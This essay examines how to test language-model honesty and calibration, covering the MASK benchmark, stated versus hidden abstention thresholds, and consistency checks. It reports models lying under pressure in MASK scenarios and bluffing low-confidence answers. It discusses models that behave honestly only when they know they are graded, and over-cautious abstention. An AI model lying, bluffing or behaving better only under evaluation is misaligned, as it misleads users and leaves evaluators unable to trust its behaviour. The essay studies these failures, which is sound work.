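To test honesty directly, a tester has to find out what the model believes and compare it with what the model tells people. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that does this. They count a model as believing something if it gives the same answer consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a page that accompanies the benchmark's leaderboard, uses the example of whether San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The test has four steps:

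1. Ask the model a neutral question about the fact three times. If the answers differ, the model has no stable belief.
2. For yes-or-no facts, ask two related questions to check that the answers fit together.
3. In a separate conversation, give the model a reason to state something false. For example, the instructions might supply the facts privately and encourage a misleading account of them.
4. Use another language model to extract the claim from each reply, then compare the claims.

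A reply that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, whether or not the belief is true. The test measures accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the facts.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 scenarios. Among the ten whose figures they list, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A truthfulness score that rises with knowledge can therefore hide a fall in honesty. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3% on MASK, compared with around 45% for the other models it tested.

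MASK's verdicts on single conversations are less reliable than its averages. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a language model read whole transcripts and judged whether they contained a lie. Its judgements often differed from MASK's, and it found lies in many transcripts that MASK had labelled honest. Ren and colleagues had reported 86% agreement with human labels, but their human labellers followed the same steps as the automated test, so they would have missed the same lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers the unreliability of single verdicts less of a problem for comparing models, which is MASK's main use.

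MASK has a larger gap on uncertainty because it treats belief as all or nothing. A model that is 60% confident in an answer might give it every time, then state it under pressure as an established fact. That would count as honest under MASK. A model whose answers vary has no belief to contradict, so it can't lie by MASK's definition. The line between consistent and varying answers is also rough. A model that answers "yes" 80% of the time has about a 52% chance of giving the same answer three times in a row, before counting the two related questions.

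A direct test of honest uncertainty would need to replace the belief with a degree of confidence, measured separately from the behaviour under test. RiskEval comes closest because it compares a model's stated confidence with its decisions to answer or abstain. But Wang and colleagues had to use stated confidence as a proxy for the model's actual confidence, which there is no agreed way to measure.

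### The case for stating the threshold

Behavioural calibration avoids asking for a confidence figure and tries to infer confidence from decisions. The argument that it does this better than a hidden penalty has five steps:

1. Whether a model answers depends on how confident it is and how confident it thinks it needs to be.
2. To learn about the first from its decisions, a tester has to fix the second.
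3. A hidden penalty leaves each model to choose its own threshold.
4. A stated threshold gives every model the same one.
5. Decisions therefore reveal more about confidence when the threshold is stated.

The first step is close to true by definition, at least for factual questions that raise no safety concerns, and the second follows from it. An invented example shows why the third matters. Two models face the same 100 questions. Both have a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 60% on each of another 30 and 20% on each of the last 30, and their confidence matches these chances. The bolder model answers when it is more than 50% confident, and the more careful one when it is more than 75% confident.

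| | Questions answered | Score at a penalty of 1 | Score at a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolder model | 70 | 38 | 6 |
| More careful model | 40 | 32 | 24 |

The two models have the same knowledge and are equally honest about it, yet the bolder one scores higher under one penalty and lower under the other. When the penalty is hidden, the higher score goes to whichever model happened to guess the tester's view of errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that if scores don't match the real harms and benefits, an overconfident or underconfident model will beat an ideal one. If the tester had stated a threshold and both models had followed it, both would have scored 38 at a threshold of 0.5 and 24 at 0.75.

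Stating the threshold also lets a reader infer the model's minimum confidence in an answer. Someone who receives only "1958" can't tell whether the model needed 30% or 90% confidence to give it. If the model follows a stated threshold of 0.9, the same answer means that the model is more than 90% confident.

The fourth step is the weakest. A tester can put the same threshold in every prompt, but many current models barely change their behaviour in response, so they are still using their own thresholds. For those models, a stated threshold has no advantage over a hidden one, except that the test reveals this failure.

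A model can fail a test of behavioural calibration without being dishonest. A benchmark can't measure a model's confidence directly, so it compares the model's decisions with whether its answers were right. Suppose a model is sincerely 95% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time. At a threshold of 0.75 it will answer, as an honest model with that confidence should, and it will lose marks. Behavioural calibration therefore requires confidence that is accurate as well as honestly expressed. Passing is still good evidence that a model's decisions convey its confidence.

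### What did the *Nature* experiments show?

Kalai and colleagues' comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA is a real case of caution distorting a ranking.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

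With no stated rule for when to abstain, GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini because it abstained more often, although o4-mini made almost four times as many errors. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate.

GPT-5-mini's caution also appears to have been justified. When told to guess, it answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about the same, fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right.

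Penalising errors without telling the models would also have ranked these two sensibly. When no rule is stated and each error loses one point, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. Stating the rule was necessary only for comparing how much the models knew.

The second experiment used the consistency check that replaces a model's answer with "I don't know" when its two attempts disagree. Each table cell gives the average score per question before and after adding the check.

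| | No rule stated, penalty 0 | No rule stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

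Kalai and colleagues point out that the check lowers every score in the first column and raises the scores in the last two, so a developer who used open rubrics would adopt it. But the check also raises the second-column scores for all four models, and for three of them the gain is larger than in the last column. Their supplementary results extend this to higher penalties. With no rule stated, the check raised scores at every threshold from 0.5 up and lowered them only under plain accuracy.

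This is considerable support for plain penalties. If the aim is to stop leaderboards from penalising a method that reduces errors, deducting a point for each error is enough, even if the model isn't told. The third column also adds little support for open rubrics, because its small gains came from a different method. At a penalty of 0, the prompt forbade abstaining, so the researchers changed the check to pick the better of the two attempts.

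The scores before the check are better evidence for stating the rule. At a penalty of 1 with no rule stated, Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5, and GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4. Stating the rule reversed that order. The scores imply that without a rule, Claude answered about 67% of the questions, GPT-5 about 93% and Grok about 96%, so the hidden penalty rewarded Claude for being more cautious by default. This is the same effect as in the invented example. The three scores were close together and the researchers didn't set out to rank the models, so the exact order matters less than that it changed.

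### Objections

People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that closed rubrics have the advantage of "ecological validity", or resemblance to real use. A hospital or law firm could still put a threshold in its assistant's standing instructions, so a model that follows thresholds would be useful even to people who never state one. This makes the skill worth having, but it doesn't make the test better at predicting how a model responds when nobody states a threshold.

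Kalai and colleagues also point out that closed rubrics could test whether the model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be, which a stated rule leaves untested. The tester would then need a suitable penalty for each question.

A model might follow a stated rule perfectly and bluff when no rule is stated. Grok 4's penalty-1 score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt included the rule, so without it the model had evidently been giving many low-confidence answers that it could have withheld. Informal requests for caution don't always prevent bluffing. In the OpenAI preprint, a model was told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and it still gave three different wrong dates. A tester can check for bluffing by running the same questions without a rule and comparing the results. That run uses a closed rubric, so this is an argument for using both kinds of rubric.

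A scoring rule also shows the model that it is being tested. MASK was designed to avoid this, and leaves out placeholder names such as "ABC Company" because unrealistic details can suggest that no one will really be deceived. But SimpleQA's trivia questions look like a test even without a scoring rule. A tester could also drop the points and state the threshold as a user's need, for example "I'll only use this date if you're at least 90% sure". If a model is much more careful when given a scoring rule than when given this kind of request, its good behaviour depends partly on knowing that it is being graded. Moon's experiments suggest that such a comparison would need several versions of each wording, since small changes had large effects on abstention.

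Finally, a model could do badly because it is poor at following instructions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which asked 15 models for probabilities on 200 questions, acknowledges a similar problem with verbalised confidence, since the figures may partly reflect how the model handles the instruction or the wording of the prompt. Moon's test in which the prompt supplies the probability of being correct is a useful control for stated thresholds. If a model fails this test, its results aren't evidence about its honesty. If it passes but ignores the threshold when it has to estimate its own confidence, as Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 largely did, the problem must lie in how it makes or uses that estimate.

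A hidden penalty involves no instruction to misunderstand, which is a real advantage when testing weaker models.

### What does the confidence track?

A model that follows every threshold is still only as reliable as the confidence behind its decisions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what that confidence measures after training. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question on science, medicine or arithmetic, how likely they were to get it right. A probe attached to each model produced the prediction.

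Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with accuracy and consistency. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whichever option they favour, from 0 when all the options are equally likely to 1 when the model gives one option all the probability. The table applies their formula to three invented cases with four options each.

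| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the correct option, 1% on each of the others | 97% | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 1% | 0.88 |
| 25% on every option | 25% | 0 |

Consistency can't distinguish a correct answer from a mistake the model always makes, so a model that used consistency as its confidence would be equally confident in both.

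Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.73 on topics left out of the training questions. For science and medicine, however, the trained confidence was more closely related to consistency than to accuracy. For example, when Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions and tested it on new medical topics, its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, even on the many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option and its accuracy was near zero.

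On arithmetic the result was reversed, and confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, so a model could learn which kinds of sum it tended to get wrong. When the researchers gave the arithmetic-trained models science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency again. Across all the tests, the further a question was from the training data, the more confidence reflected consistency. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports a compatible result: training confidence on whether answers were correct beat other methods at first, but the advantage disappeared when the subject changed.

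Yax and colleagues suggest that this is because a model has access only to what it has learned, not to the truth. It may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one and be unable to tell them apart. They cite a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in what they see also follows their consistency more than their accuracy.

The study covers small models that answered without reasoning, and the researchers measured confidence with a probe, not from the models' words or decisions. Larger models may do better, but the *Nature* consistency check shows that repeated errors are common in them too. The published scores imply that, after the check removed every answer on which the two attempts disagreed, wrong answers still made up about 9% of all questions for Gemini 3 Pro, 14% for GPT-5, 15% for Grok 4 and 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. In those cases the model made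 a mistake twice and judged the two attempts consistent.

A system that relied on consistency would fail to catch such errors at any threshold. A benchmark with an answer key would count them, whether it used stated thresholds or a hidden penalty, but a user has no answer key. The errors aren't dishonest either, since a model that states a firmly held mistake with full confidence is reporting its confidence accurately.

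A model's confidence in its answer can also fail to reveal a flaw in the question. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five open models on real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rested on a false assumption. Such a question has no correct answer as asked, so a behaviourally calibrated model should decline it at every threshold above 0, or point out the mistake. Given one sound question and one flawed one, a classifier based on the model's confidence in its answer identified the flawed one 50–58% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used the model's internal activations did so 69–73% of the time.

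Telling a model to check a question's assumptions made it challenge sound questions as well as flawed ones. The challenges became more precise when Wagner used the internal classifier to choose which questions got the instruction. So the model contained some of the relevant information, but the confidence that would be compared with a threshold didn't reflect it.

### Four kinds of failure

Which measure works best depends on what is wrong with the model. The table compares a hidden penalty, stated thresholds, and a RiskEval-style check of the model's stated confidence against its decisions.

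| | Hidden penalty | Stated thresholds | Confidence against decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | Detects it only if errors are common | Detect it | Detects it if the model admits doubt |
| Too cautious | Can't tell it from ignorance | Detect it | Detects it if the model claims confidence |
| Words and decisions disagree | Misses it | Miss it if the decisions are right | Detects it |
| Honest only when told the rules | Lowers its score | Miss it | Misses it if the prompt states the rules |

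Under a hidden penalty for wrong answers, a model that always guesses when unsure can outscore one that abstains, if it knows more. If the score is right answers minus wrong ones, a model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 90 right scores 80. Another that gets 75 right and abstains on the other 25 scores 75, although it never gives a wrong answer. Stated thresholds reveal the guessing, provided that some of the questions are hard for the model, because it answers everything at a threshold of 0.9 just as it does at 0. MASK would not detect the guessing. If the model makes the same guess every time, MASK counts the guess as a belief, and if the guesses vary, there is no belief for the model to contradict.

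For an over-cautious model, the threshold of 0 is the useful one, because it elicits the answers that the model would otherwise withhold. If most of them are right, the model was withholding knowledge. GPT-5-mini's answers were mostly wrong, so its abstentions were reasonable. A hidden penalty can't distinguish these cases, and neither can MASK. According to a post announcing *The MASK Benchmark*, a model that evades every question counts as never lying, and the test doesn't measure lies of omission.

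Detecting the third failure requires measuring both when the model abstains and how much confidence it reports. A model that abstains at the right thresholds but reports 99% confidence in every answer would pass a test of stated thresholds, yet mislead anyone who trusted its reported confidence. Comparing the two measurements reveals the conflict but not which one reflects the model's actual uncertainty. Checking both against the answer key would show which is more accurate, and that is often the best available clue.

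Tests with stated thresholds can't detect the last kind of model, because stating the threshold is what makes it behave well. When a user asks an ordinary question, this model answers even when it is unsure. A hidden penalty for wrong answers lowers its score, but a low score could equally mean that the model knows little. The clearest sign is how much the score changes when the tester states the rule and keeps the penalty the same. At a penalty of 1, the change was 0.20 for Grok 4 and 0.03 for Gemini 3 Pro.

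Such a change isn't entirely due to dishonesty. Without a stated threshold, a model might reasonably decide that an answer with a 40% chance of being right is worth giving. The answer is a bluff if the model presents it as known, but a grader that sorts replies into correct, wrong and abstained doesn't record whether the model said "I think".

### Using the measures together

A combined test would ask each question in three ways: with no rule, at several stated thresholds, and with a request for a confidence figure. Each version would need a fresh conversation so the model couldn't adjust one reply to match another.

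Suppose a model answers a question at a threshold of 0.5 but declines it at 0.75. It also states 95% confidence in its answer, and gives that answer without qualification when there is no rule. Its decisions suggest a confidence between 50% and 75%, so its words overstate the confidence it acts on. If about 60% of its answers to many such questions are right, its decisions were the better guide to its accuracy. If 95% are right, its stated confidence was accurate and the model is too cautious at 0.75. Neither a hidden penalty nor stated thresholds could separate these explanations without the stated confidence figures.

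The model's replies when no threshold is stated would show how cautious it is by default. If it answers roughly the same questions as it does at a stated threshold of 0.3, an ordinary answer means something like "I'm more than 30% sure". A developer could publish that figure, and users could decide whether it was high enough for their purposes.

With four thresholds, the test would need six replies to each question instead of one. It should also record hedges, and include questions with false assumptions and questions on which models tend to repeat the same mistake. When a model is very confident in a wrong answer, the confidence it expresses will match its decisions to answer or abstain at every threshold, so only checking the answer against the key will reveal the error.
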